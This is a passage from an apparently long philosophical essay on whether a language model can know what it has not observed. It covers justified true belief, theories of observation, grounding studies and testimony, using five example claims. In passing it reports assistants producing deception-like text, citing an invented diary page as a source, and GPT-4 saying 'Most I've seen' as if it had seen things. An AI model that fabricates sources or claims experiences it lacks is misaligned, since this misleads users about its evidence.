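# Whether a Language Model Can Know What It Has Not Observed

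## The question, its terms and five example claims

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and how it differs from opinion. One of its old questions, whether someone can know what they have not observed, now comes up in conversations with language models. These are neural networks trained to predict text and, in the products most people use, trained further to act as assistants. A user asks such an assistant where Napoleon died, and it replies that it knows he died on Saint Helena in 1821. The user objects that it can say only that it believes this, not that it knows it, because it has never seen Napoleon, Saint Helena or anything else.

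The objection goes back to Plato. In *Theaetetus* (translated 1921), Socrates describes judges who hear a robbery case without eyewitnesses. A skilful lawyer persuades them and their verdict is correct, but Socrates says they judged without knowledge, because they relied on hearsay about something one can know only by seeing it. Plato's *Meno* (translated 1924) gives a similar example of a man who has the right opinion about the road to Larisa but has never been there and does not really know the way. He guides travellers just as well as someone who knows it.

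The passage about the judges supports the user more than the one in the *Meno* does. The judges lack knowledge because they did not see the event. In the *Meno*, what is missing is reasoning, since Socrates goes on to say that true opinions tend to run away until reasoning about causes ties them down and they become knowledge. But the remark about the judges covers only matters that one can know by sight "and in no other way". The user must therefore also assume that a death in 1821 is such a matter, which would mean that no living historian knows of it either, since none of them saw it.

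### Three questions in one objection

The user's reply treats three questions as one. The first is whether the model has a belief about Napoleon. The second is whether that belief, if it exists, amounts to knowledge. The third is whether the assistant should say "I know", say "I believe", or simply state that Napoleon died on Saint Helena.

Someone can answer the question about words without granting the model any beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on how training leads language models to produce deception-like text, denies that models have beliefs but assesses their statements as claims to knowledge anyway, because users treat those statements as informative. On this view, "The capital of France is Paris" is a knowledge claim whatever happens inside the model, and "Your package arrives Tuesday" is an unjustified assertion if the system has no access to tracking data. The package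 example is convincing, but the view still needs to explain what it means for a system without beliefs to have good grounds for a statement. Access to data is only part of that, because a system could have the tracking data and still produce "Tuesday" for an unrelated reason.

### Knowledge, belief, credence and justification

The knowledge in dispute is knowledge *that* something is so, which philosophers call propositional knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), last revised in January 2026, distinguishes it from acquaintance, as when Susan knows Alyssa or knows Vancouver. Philosophers disagree about how propositional knowledge relates to knowing how to ride a bicycle. The user's objection may be persuasive partly because it draws on the idea of acquaintance. A model is not acquainted with Saint Helena as an islander is, but whether it can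 know that Napoleon died there is a separate question.

**Belief** is the state of taking a claim to be true. In everyday English, "I believe the shop is open" often signals doubt, but the philosophical term does not. A person can also believe something without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that it is the 21st century, which most people believe all day without considering either. Theories of belief differ widely on what it takes for a person, an animal or a machine to believe something.

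**Credence** is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 0 means the person is certain that the claim is false, 1 means they are certain that it is true, and 0.5 means they find it as likely to be true as false. Credence is usually measured with bets. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Their credence that it is open is 3/(3+1), or 0.75, so they should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

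Lotteries give a reason to distinguish belief from high credence. A rational person with a ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still, as some people see it, regard the question as open. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If both descriptions are right, a person can be more confident of something they do not believe than of something they do. The belief that matters for knowledge is usually the outright kind, which is closer to having settled a question than to finding one answer probable. Language models routinely compute probabilities, but a high probability inside a model is not yet a settled belief, and may not be a credence either.

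"Know" is a **factive** verb, meaning that one can know only what is true. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody knows that it is, however sure they feel. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued that the verb is not factive, because people sometimes use it for things that turned out to be false. For example, when a team that is far behind wins in the last seconds, spectators may say they "knew" it would lose. Most epistemologists think the spectators are exaggerating.

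"Believe" is not factive, so a person can correctly report believing something false. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues used a test called KaBLE to show that language models often fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief when that belief is false. The models check the claim and override the user's report of their own opinion, in effect treating "I believe" as factive. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) builds on this test.

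**Justification** is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, such as evidence or a reliable source. Requiring it excludes lucky guesses from knowledge. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, he had a true belief but did not know. A belief can be justified even if the believer has never defended it to anyone, although the word "justification" suggests otherwise. Most people have never defended their belief that five plus five equals ten and would not know how to, but they still know it.

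A person can also have good evidence for a belief without basing the belief on it. In the Encyclopedia's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Philosophers say that she has propositional justification (the reasons are there) without doxastic justification (the belief rests on them properly), and they usually tie knowledge to the doxastic kind. The delivery system that had the tracking data but produced "Tuesday" for some other reason is in much the same position. From here on, a **well-supported belief** is one with strong justification, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

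### Justified true belief, and a case against it

Put together, these notions give the best-known definition of knowledge. A person knows a claim if and only if three conditions hold:

1. the claim is true;
2. the person believes it; and
3. the person's belief is justified.

"If and only if" means that each condition is required and that the three together are enough. Philosophers often call this definition the traditional analysis, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the tradition is something of a convenient fiction, since it was mainly the definition's critics who spelled it out.

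The most famous critic is Edmund Gettier, who argued in the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that the conditions are not enough. He assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if a person is justified in believing one thing, correctly deduces a second from it and accepts the second on that basis, they are justified in believing the second too.

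Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he is justified because he deduced it from a claim for which he had strong evidence. Yet he does not know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, and he based it on the coins in Jones's.

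A **Gettier case** is any justified true belief that is true by luck in this way. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described such a case around 770, long before the term existed. Thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot they happen to find real water under a rock. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. They have proposed many repairs and replacements but have not agreed on one.

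Smith cannot detect the problem himself. If somebody had asked him that morning, he could have said "I know" in good faith and with good evidence. So a person or an assistant who says "I know" is claiming more than that their evidence is good.

Most philosophers still regard each of the three conditions as necessary, but some have doubted the belief condition. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who thinks he is merely guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but who gets this and many other answers right because he once learned them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date but does not believe it. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he is too unsure to know. If Radford is right, proving that language models have no beliefs would not prove that they know nothing.

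### How a language model comes to make claims

A language model begins as a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its developers run a huge amount of text through it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that did. After enough sentences about Napoleon's exile, the network rates "Helena" as very likely to follow "Napoleon died on Saint", though nobody entered the fact by hand. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that such models learn their own strategies during training and that the developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. The developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant. They train it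 on example conversations, have people or other programs score its answers, and adjust the weights to favour what scored well. This stage shapes much of how an assistant talks, including when it says "I know".

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed, and it has two sources of information. Its **context** is the text and images it receives in the current conversation, including results from tools it can call, such as a web search or a weather service. Its **stored information** is what it can reproduce from its trained weights without help from the context. Stored information ends at the **training cutoff**, the date of the latest training text. A model may use stored information to guess at later events, but it can only receive news of them through the context.

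### Unobserved and unobservable claims

The user complained that the model had not seen the thing in question. The claim about Napoleon is therefore an **unobserved claim**, one whose subject the speaker has not observed, though someone else may have. The label depends on who is speaking, so the claim that a certain kitchen has a blue door is unobserved for a stranger but observed for the cook. People were with Napoleon on the island when he died, but none of them are alive now, so the claim about his death is unobserved for every living speaker.

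An **unobservable claim** is one whose subject nobody can observe, at least with present means. In a close example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a coin and never looks at the result. The coin may have come up heads whether or not anyone can find out. While it lies on the floor, anyone could look, so the claim that it came up heads is merely unobserved. Once somebody has picked the coin up and spent it, the claim is unobservable, but it is still as true or false as it was before. The difference matters for an assistant because it may still be able to ask somebody who looked if a claim is only unobserved.

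### The five claims

The chapters that follow test each notion on the same five claims. In each case the speaker is an assistant.

- **(A)** Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821.
- **(B)** It is raining in Oslo now.
- **(C)** The user who wrote this message is upset.
- **(D)** This lottery ticket, drawn but not yet announced, has lost.
- **(E)** "I added 36 and 59 by carrying the one."

Claim A is old and appears in many texts, so a model can produce it from stored information alone. Claim B is about a moment later than any training cutoff. Anyone in Oslo can check it by looking out a window, but a model without a weather report in its context has only general information about Norway's climate. If the context includes a report, the report's age matters, because the claim can become false within an hour.

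For C, the evidence is the wording and punctuation of the message, and perhaps what the user wrote earlier. The user can tell far better than anyone else whether they are upset. It is open to dispute whether another person can ever observe that someone is upset, or can observe only signs such as tears or capital letters.

Claim D resembles the lottery case above, except that the draw has taken place. The ticket has already won or lost, and the organisers may know which. The assistant has only the odds and no information about this particular ticket, though in a large enough lottery the odds can support a credence arbitrarily close to 1 that it lost.

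Claim E is about the speaker. The assistant, asked for the sum, answered 95 and then said it had used the method children learn at school: six and nine make fifteen, write the five, carry the one, and three plus five plus one makes nine. The arithmetic is right, but E is a claim about what happened inside the model. Anthropic's post raises the same doubt about the reasoning Claude writes out step by step, which may reflect the steps the model took or may sometimes be a plausible argument for an answer already fixed. Someone who adds on paper can point to the carried 1, but checking E requires looking inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates the internal mechanisms of one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method called circuit tracing.

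## What observation is, and what reaches a language model

A user who objects that the assistant has never seen Napoleon assumes that seeing something gives a kind of knowledge that reading about it does not. Bertrand Russell drew the best-known version of this distinction in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A person has **knowledge by acquaintance** of whatever they are directly aware of, without inferring it. They have **knowledge by description** of a thing when they know that exactly one thing fits a certain phrase, such as "the emperor who lost at Waterloo".

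Russell thought people are acquainted with far fewer things than everyday speech suggests. Someone who looks at and touches a table is acquainted with a patch of brown and a feeling of hardness, which he called sense-data. They know the table itself only by description, as the object that causes those sensations. In Russell's example of a person, only Bismarck could be acquainted with Bismarck himself. A friend who met him relied on certain sights and sounds, and a later historian relies on phrases such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire".

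This gives the user less than they want, because a doctor at Napoleon's bedside on Saint Helena would also have known him by description. But the doctor had sense-data to build on, and Russell thought everyone needs them. He held that to understand a statement, a person must be acquainted with everything it is ultimately composed of. If a language model is acquainted with nothing, on this principle it cannot even understand the statement that Napoleon died on Saint Helena. Many later philosophers rejected the principle. Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that a sensation of red is not itself knowledge, because knowing that something is red requires concepts that the sensation does not supply. Whether a model's words refer to Napoleon at all is a dispute about meaning, which belongs with the question of belief.

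### Where observation ends

Acquaintance is a relation to one's own experience. Scientists use "observe" for a relation to things in the world, and philosophers have argued about how far instruments can extend observation.

*The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (Grover Maxwell, 1962) describes a series of cases in which a person looks at something through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. Each case differs so little from the next that any line between seeing and inferring looks arbitrary. Maxwell concluded that the line depends on human bodies and the instruments people happen to have, and does not separate what is real from what is not.

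Bas van Fraassen accepted in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that "observable" is vague, but argued that a vague word is usable if it has clear cases on both sides. Jupiter's moons are observable even though people usually see them through telescopes, because an astronaut who went there could see them with the naked eye. A charged particle in a cloud chamber leaves a visible trail of droplets, but no one could see the particle from any distance. Van Fraassen therefore drew the line at what human beings can detect with their unaided senses. He used it to say how much a person must believe to accept a scientific theory. In his view, they need only believe the theory's claims about observable things.

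Astrophysicists say that they observe the centre of the Sun, and Dudley Shapere took this literally in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982). On his account, we directly observe a thing if information from it reaches a suitable receptor without interference. Light from the Sun's core fails this test because the gas absorbs and re-emits it for many thousands of years before any escapes from the surface. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, fly straight out and reach the Earth in about eight minutes. In a South Dakota mine, a few of them turned chlorine atoms in a huge tank of cleaning fluid into argon atoms, which physicists counted.

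Shapere distinguished two roles that philosophers had given observation, perceptual experience and source of evidence, and argued that science needs only the second. Neutrinos, for example, can provide evidence even though nobody has a sensation of them. Much of the disagreement is about which role matters. Shapere was describing how people gain evidence from instruments they understand. Readers who think of observation as experience will find his account too broad, since a rain gauge is also a receptor and nobody supposes that it knows anything. But a rain gauge doesn't understand how it works, so it doesn't gain evidence in the way Shapere described.

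### What reaches a model

These philosophers' criteria can be applied to each channel through which information enters a language model, though none of them was writing about language models. Under van Fraassen's criterion, nothing that reaches a model is observation, because a model has no human senses. He did allow that the community whose senses set the standard could one day widen. Applying Maxwell's and Shapere's accounts requires looking more closely at each channel.

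**Training text** is the largest channel for most models. People who were with Napoleon when he died wrote letters and memoirs, later authors drew on them, and developers trained a network on the result. An unbroken chain of causes connects his death to the network's weights, but people selected, condensed and translated the information at several points. By Shapere's test each writer is a source of interference, and a biographer does not count as another lens in Maxwell's series. The same text also contains novels and mistakes, which no such chain connects to the events they describe.

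Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a word to an index number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" does not contain a car, so the listener supplies the box on wheels from memory. Text therefore carries only the index numbers and the relations among them. A model can work out from these which entries are alike, but it can only infer from an entry's neighbours what that entry looks, sounds or smells like.

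**The user's words** come from someone present at the time. When a user types in anger, their mood is among the causes of the message, so their words are the main channel for claim C, that the user is upset. The characters arrive intact, so by Shapere's test the model receives the message directly, but not the mood, because the user chooses what to write and can hide or fake a feeling. Someone who sees a friend crying is better placed to judge the friend's mood, though the friend could be acting too.

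**Images** come closest to ordinary seeing. Light from a scene strikes a camera's sensor, and software converts the stored picture into numbers for the network. In Maxwell's series, a camera would come soon after binoculars. An image also meets Shapere's test if nobody has edited or generated it, though the model may be unable to tell. Van Fraassen's refusal looks weakest for images. Paul Churchland had already challenged him by imagining humanoids born with an electron microscope fixed over one eye, who would seem to observe viruses with their own organ. A machine built around a camera raises the same difficulty.

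A model's answer may not depend on an image in its context. According to Xie and Alanwar, vision-language models often answer without using the image, and models that take audio answer questions about a voice from its transcript. When they gave models pictures and text with conflicting cues, the models gave more weight to the more reliable cue, but adjusted by only 11 to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. A model that repeats "red bus" from a caption has not observed the bus, even if its context includes a clear photograph of it.

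**Tool and sensor output** usually reaches a model as text. Rain falling into a gauge causes the gauge's reading, so the reading meets Shapere's test much as the neutrino counts do. A gauge forms no image, so it falls outside Maxwell's series as he gave it, but he concluded that the line is arbitrary, which leaves little reason to exclude it. A web search returns what people wrote, and a weather forecast is a calculation from earlier measurements. The characters "rain, 2.1 mm" look the same in the context whether a gauge produced them or somebody typed them, so the model depends on labels and timestamps to distinguish the two.

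The last candidate is the model's own **activations**, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Russell counted awareness of one's own thoughts as acquaintance, so if a model is acquainted with anything, it should be acquainted with something in its activations. But being close to a cause is not enough to observe it, since a person's neurons produce all their thoughts and no one observes their neurons by thinking. Researchers who record a network's activations have a receptor in Shapere's sense. Experiments on self-knowledge must determine whether the model has such a receptor, and claim E, about carrying the one, depends on the outcome.

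### Rain in Oslo

Claim B, that it is raining in Oslo now, shows how much difference the channel makes. Suppose it rains there during one hour in ten. (This figure and those that follow are made up.) An assistant with no tool and no report from the user has only this rate to go on, so its credence should be 0.1, and if it says that it is raining, it can be right only by luck.

Now suppose that the context contains a two-minute-old reading from a weather station in the city, and that the reading says rain. The gauge reports rain in 95% of rainy moments and, through faults, in 1% of dry ones. The credence should rise to

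(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

The top line is the chance that it is raining and the gauge reports it, and the bottom line adds the chance of a false report. On Shapere's account, the assistant and its gauge have together observed rain at the station, though only the rain that fell two minutes ago. For van Fraassen, the rain is observable because anyone standing there could see it, but the assistant has not observed it.

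In the third version there is no tool, and the user writes, "I'm in Oslo and it's pouring." Suppose that users write this in 90% of the conversations they hold while it rains, and in only one in a thousand of those they hold while it is dry. The credence should then be

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99.

The user may have observed the rain, but the assistant has not observed it on any of the accounts. Its evidence is still better than it was with the gauge. With different figures, the gauge would give the better evidence, for instance if the user were in a windowless office and repeating the morning's forecast. How good the evidence is and whether it came by observation are therefore separate questions. The next chapter discusses whether a report like the user's can give knowledge.

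### How much appearance language carries

Studying people born blind is one way to measure what language can convey about things that others see. John Locke thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but would think the word meant something like the flowers' texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people in person, and another 35 sighted people online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the blind and sighted groups' agreement on which animals went together was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants made consistent piles of white, pink and grey animals, among other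 colours, but blind participants did not.

Blind participants did worst on colour, although it was the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and largely agreed on the labels, whereas their labels for shape were long and varied. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings, but not that they have a red breast.

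The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf, while 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight, as when more blind than sighted participants (55% against 20%) correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily. Kim and colleagues could not rule out an explanation closer to Locke's, that blind people learn shapes better than colours because they have felt shapes but never experienced colours.

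Later work makes the second explanation less attractive. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) studied what people understand about why things have the colours they do, rather than what they know about the colours of particular things. Blind and sighted adults both judged that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and could explain why, as the National Eye Institute (2021) reported. Both groups also thought that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. A person can understand these patterns without having learned the arbitrary fact that bananas are yellow.

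In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023 how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and only one in each pair had a reason to be colourful. Individual sighted people's answers correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and for blind people the figure was 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of individuals in either group. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to the artefacts that had a reason to be colourful.

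So the information is in the language, though people and models may extract it in different ways. GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. Blind people often don't know arbitrary facts like these, and GPT-4 may have had enough text to memorise them. Text also has biases. Hauptman and colleagues note that smaller models sometimes answer "green" for a banana, because people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual.

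In a broader test, language models matched people least when rating how words relate to the senses and bodily movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales by four models, now several generations old, with ratings by thousands of people. On scales such as how exciting a word is, it found no evidence in 16 of 28 comparisons that the model matched a person less well than another person would. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, and in 2 of 20 for bodily movement.

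The gap has narrowed in newer models, at least when someone asks them directly. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste and touch. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, where the estimated maximum, given how much people agree with one another, is 0.89. But when the models listed what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", the kinds of things they listed matched people's lists at 0.37 at best, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer feelings. Similarly, some blind people can say that bananas are yellow but make little use of colour when they judge how alike two fruits are.

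Adding images to a model's training improves its results on some tests of sensory knowledge but not others. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images as well as text matched people better on vision-related scales. On tests of sensory contrasts, however, *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that vision-language models did no better than their text-only counterparts, and sometimes worse. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports a result that may help explain this. The researchers used image training to teach new facts to three models that produce both text and images, then tested whether the models could draw each fact and whether they could state it. On average, the models drew far more of the facts correctly than they stated. A model can therefore learn something from images and still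 fail to express it in words.

### Lacking an experience and lacking a fact

These results concern facts about how things look, but people often cite them in arguments about experience. The usual example is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has learned everything about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she seems to learn something new. Lee and Lim (2024) applied this argument to models that learn only from text in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*. They built ten tasks in which a model had to work out from 50 labelled examples what feature distinguished one group of phrases, such as ending with a punctuation mark. Guessing would score 50%. Five of the six text-only models averaged between 45% and 52%, and the sixth averaged 60%.

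That result, from an earlier generation of models, shows a failure to spot a pattern rather than the lack of experience that the comparison with Mary suggests. Whether a phrase ends with a full stop is a fact about spelling, which a person could learn without ever seeing print. Lee and Lim withheld the rule because a model given the rule could work out the answer from memorised facts about letters.

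Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. Jackson originally thought she learns a fact that no textbook could have given her. Earl Conee replied that she gains no new information, only acquaintance with the experience of red. Mary is also better equipped than a text-only model because, as *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out, she would see greys in her room through the same cone cells that detect colour. Even if Jackson's original view is right and only those who have seen red can know what it is like, the model would be cut off only from facts about what experiences are like. The date of Napoleon's death, rain in Oslo and a losing lottery ticket are not facts of that kind. Claim C comes closer because it is about a feeling, but an assistant could be right that a user is upset without knowing what being upset is like.

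The two losses can also occur separately in people. A blind participant who says that polar bears are white knows the fact without having had the experience. Most of the sighted participants did not say that sharks have scales, though they have presumably seen one, at least in pictures. An assistant can look up a missing fact, but that will never give it the experience, and it misleads people if it talks as though it had had that experience. For example, when Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its answer about the colours of an instruction manual, its reply began "Most I've seen".

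## Knowing through testimony and inference

The user who denied that the assistant could know where Napoleon died was relying on a short argument:

1. The assistant did not observe Napoleon's death.
2. Nobody knows that something happened unless they observed it.
3. Therefore the assistant does not know that Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the assistant did not observe the death in any ordinary sense. So the argument's soundness depends on whether knowledge requires observation.

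That requirement excludes most of what people think they know. Robin Hill, in a piece for Communications of the ACM, gives the example of birthdays, which people say they know because their parents told them. People were present at their own births but don't remember them. Dinosaurs are a harder case because no human ever saw one alive. Palaeontologists inferred from bones, teeth and footprints that dinosaurs had lived.

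A defender could accept all this and say that people only believe, rather than know, that they were born on the day they celebrate. Hill sees some reason for caution, since people often tell each other falsehoods. But by that standard historians would not know that Napoleon died either, because they did not see it, so the assistant's ignorance would have nothing to do with its being a machine.

A better repair keeps the idea that knowledge starts from observation but allows people to pass it on. Someone can then know about an event they did not observe only if they are connected in the right way to somebody who did. This rule allows people to know their own birthdays, because a parent was there. It allows knowledge of dinosaurs if it also counts people who observed traces, such as bones. The rule has to exclude arithmetic, since nobody needs to observe anything to find that 36 plus 59 is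 95.

People witnessed Napoleon's death, so the repaired premise does not by itself rule out the assistant's knowing about it. The remaining question is whether a language model is connected to those witnesses in the right way, and philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what kind of connection is required.

### What connects a hearer to a witness

In philosophy, **testimony** means learning a fact from what someone says or writes, in court or anywhere else. David Hume argued in his essay on miracles (1748) that reports deserve trust only because experience shows that they usually match the facts. He thought hearers should trust them less when witnesses contradict each other, are few, or gain something by being believed. His view is called reductionism because it reduces testimony to ordinary inference from what the hearer has observed. On this view, if a tourist knows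 the way from a stranger's directions, it is because directions have proved right before.

C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that no one has checked more than a tiny share of the reports they accept. Hume wrote of "experience" as if it were all of humanity's, but each person learns of other people's experience mostly through testimony, so his argument is circular. Some reductionists now require only that a hearer have reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion, without having to show that testimony in general is reliable.

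Thomas Reid had already taken the opposite view in 1764. He thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that children who waited for proof of their parents' reliability would never learn anything. Coady and Tyler Burge developed this into modern anti-reductionism. According to Burge, a person may accept an intelligible message that someone presents as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Critics think this excuses gullibility, because a hearer who knows little will have few reasons to doubt.

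Philosophers have often assumed that speakers can pass on only knowledge they have. Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately, from good sources, because she considers that her duty. Her pupils come to know that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, although she does not believe it. Lackey concluded that a hearer's knowledge depends on how reliable the speaker's statements are, rather than on what the speaker believes. Others reply that the teacher only relays the knowledge of the biologists whose work she teaches.

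Both views allow a link in the chain of testimony to have no beliefs. Lackey's view requires that link to produce reliable statements, while her critics' view requires someone earlier in the chain to know the fact, as several people did in Napoleon's case.

### Whether training on text is testimony

A language model might take part in testimony as a speaker, when it answers a user, or as a hearer, when developers train it. Most philosophical work concerns the model as a speaker. Testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack, as Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. The philosopher Ori Freiman therefore introduced the term "AI-testimony" in 2024 for outputs that resemble testimony.

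Bell doubts that new terms help much with practical questions, such as when people are justified in relying on a chatbot. He recommends reasoning about the system as if it were a human testifier while keeping track of the differences, much as scientists reason with a model. The thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* accepts that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not a credible testifier of the standard kind. These proposals are about what a user can learn from an assistant. The chapter on "I know" and "I believe" covers the dispute over whether an assistant can assert anything.

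The people who wrote memoirs of Napoleon's last days intended to inform their readers, but it is doubtful that a language model in training is a reader in the sense that testimony requires. Reid's child believes what a parent says, whereas training adjusts the model to predict the next words, in the same way for a memoir, a novel and a forged letter. Predicting text well may require picking up a good deal of truth, because accurate accounts of the same event tend to agree. But training still rewards a correctly predicted falsehood as much as a correctly predicted fact.

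Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, concludes that a text-trained model "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". People's reports and corrections have shaped its output, but it was never a hearer who trusted someone under shared norms or a speaker who took responsibility for a claim. Reynolds also holds that a model's output is answerable to the facts only if people corrected the training text by comparing it with the facts, and the effects of those corrections survive in the trained model. A model trained on propaganda may not meet this condition, even though its training text came from people, because they may have corrected the text only to match the party line.

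Reynolds explains when models get things right, without defining knowledge. But his condition is a good candidate for the "right way" in the repaired premise, because it distinguishes someone who reads a historian from someone who reads a propagandist. It has to be applied to each claim separately, because the same model may be well connected to Napoleon's death and badly connected to a war that only one side has written about.

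### Napoleon's death, from witness to weights

Napoleon died at Longwood House on 5 May 1821. General Bertrand, who had followed him into exile, kept a diary, and the valet Marchand later wrote memoirs. British army surgeons attended the autopsy. Historians compared the accounts, encyclopedias summarized their work, and websites copied the encyclopedias. The date reached the training text through these copies.

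Bertrand's diary has an author, a place and a date. An encyclopedia entry on Napoleon keeps the date of his death and perhaps a footnote. Training on that entry adjusts the same weights as training on every other page, and leaves no general record of which page contributed what. Reynolds therefore expects models to preserve what many texts share better than they preserve quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. For example, an assistant may give the right date for Napoleon's death but cite an invented page of Bertrand's diary as the source.

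Forgetting where a fact came from does not, on its own, mean that a person no longer knows it. Most people don't remember who first told them about Saint Helena, yet they still know about it. Losing the date of a text can do more harm. A London newspaper of June 1821 could still describe Napoleon as a living prisoner, because news of his death did not arrive until July. A reader who has only that sentence, without the paper's date, cannot explain why it conflicts with later accounts.

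A language model is especially likely to miss retractions. A newspaper may print a correction once, after other papers have copied the mistake fifty times, and all fifty copies can end up in the training text. A correction published after the training cutoff isn't reflected in the weights at all. If historians discovered tomorrow that the accepted date of an event was wrong, an assistant without the news in its context would keep giving the old one.

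Repetition can strengthen a claim, but only if the reports are at least partly independent. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds, and each witness's report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a credence of about 0.98. One report and two copies of it raise the odds only to 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8, and further copies would not change them. The original accounts of Napoleon's death are fairly independent, since his French companions and the British surgeons served opposing sides and wrote separately. Most web pages that give the date of his death, however, add no evidence beyond those accounts.

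Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 models respond to repetition in their context. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or event that disagreed on one detail, and named an invented source for each table. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. When the researchers included one social media user's table twice, against a single government table, all the models favoured the social media user. The average shift was 30 percentage points, although the repeated table added no new source. When they instead showed the table once and attributed it to two different users, the average shift was about 6 points and the models still favoured the government.

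A careful reader would do the reverse, because a second user, unlike a duplicate, might be a second witness. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. The models had at most 72 billion weights and had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so larger models that reason first may do better.

### Inferring that a user is upset

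Claim C, that the user is upset, need not come from a witness. Suppose the user has only written, "I have asked THREE TIMES. Where is my refund???" The assistant can then use **inference to the best explanation**, which Gilbert Harman named in 1965. This means considering what could have produced the evidence and accepting the hypothesis that explains it best, provided the explanation is good enough. Palaeontologists use the same method to infer from bones that dinosaurs existed.

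The user may be upset, which would explain the capitals, the question marks and the complaint about earlier requests. But they may also type like this every day, have learned that angry customers get faster refunds, be pasting a message from a relative, or be testing how the assistant handles complaints. The assistant can choose between these explanations by looking for evidence that would differ depending on which is true. For example, someone who always uses capitals will have used them in calmer messages too, and someone who is only testing the assistant may have no order number.

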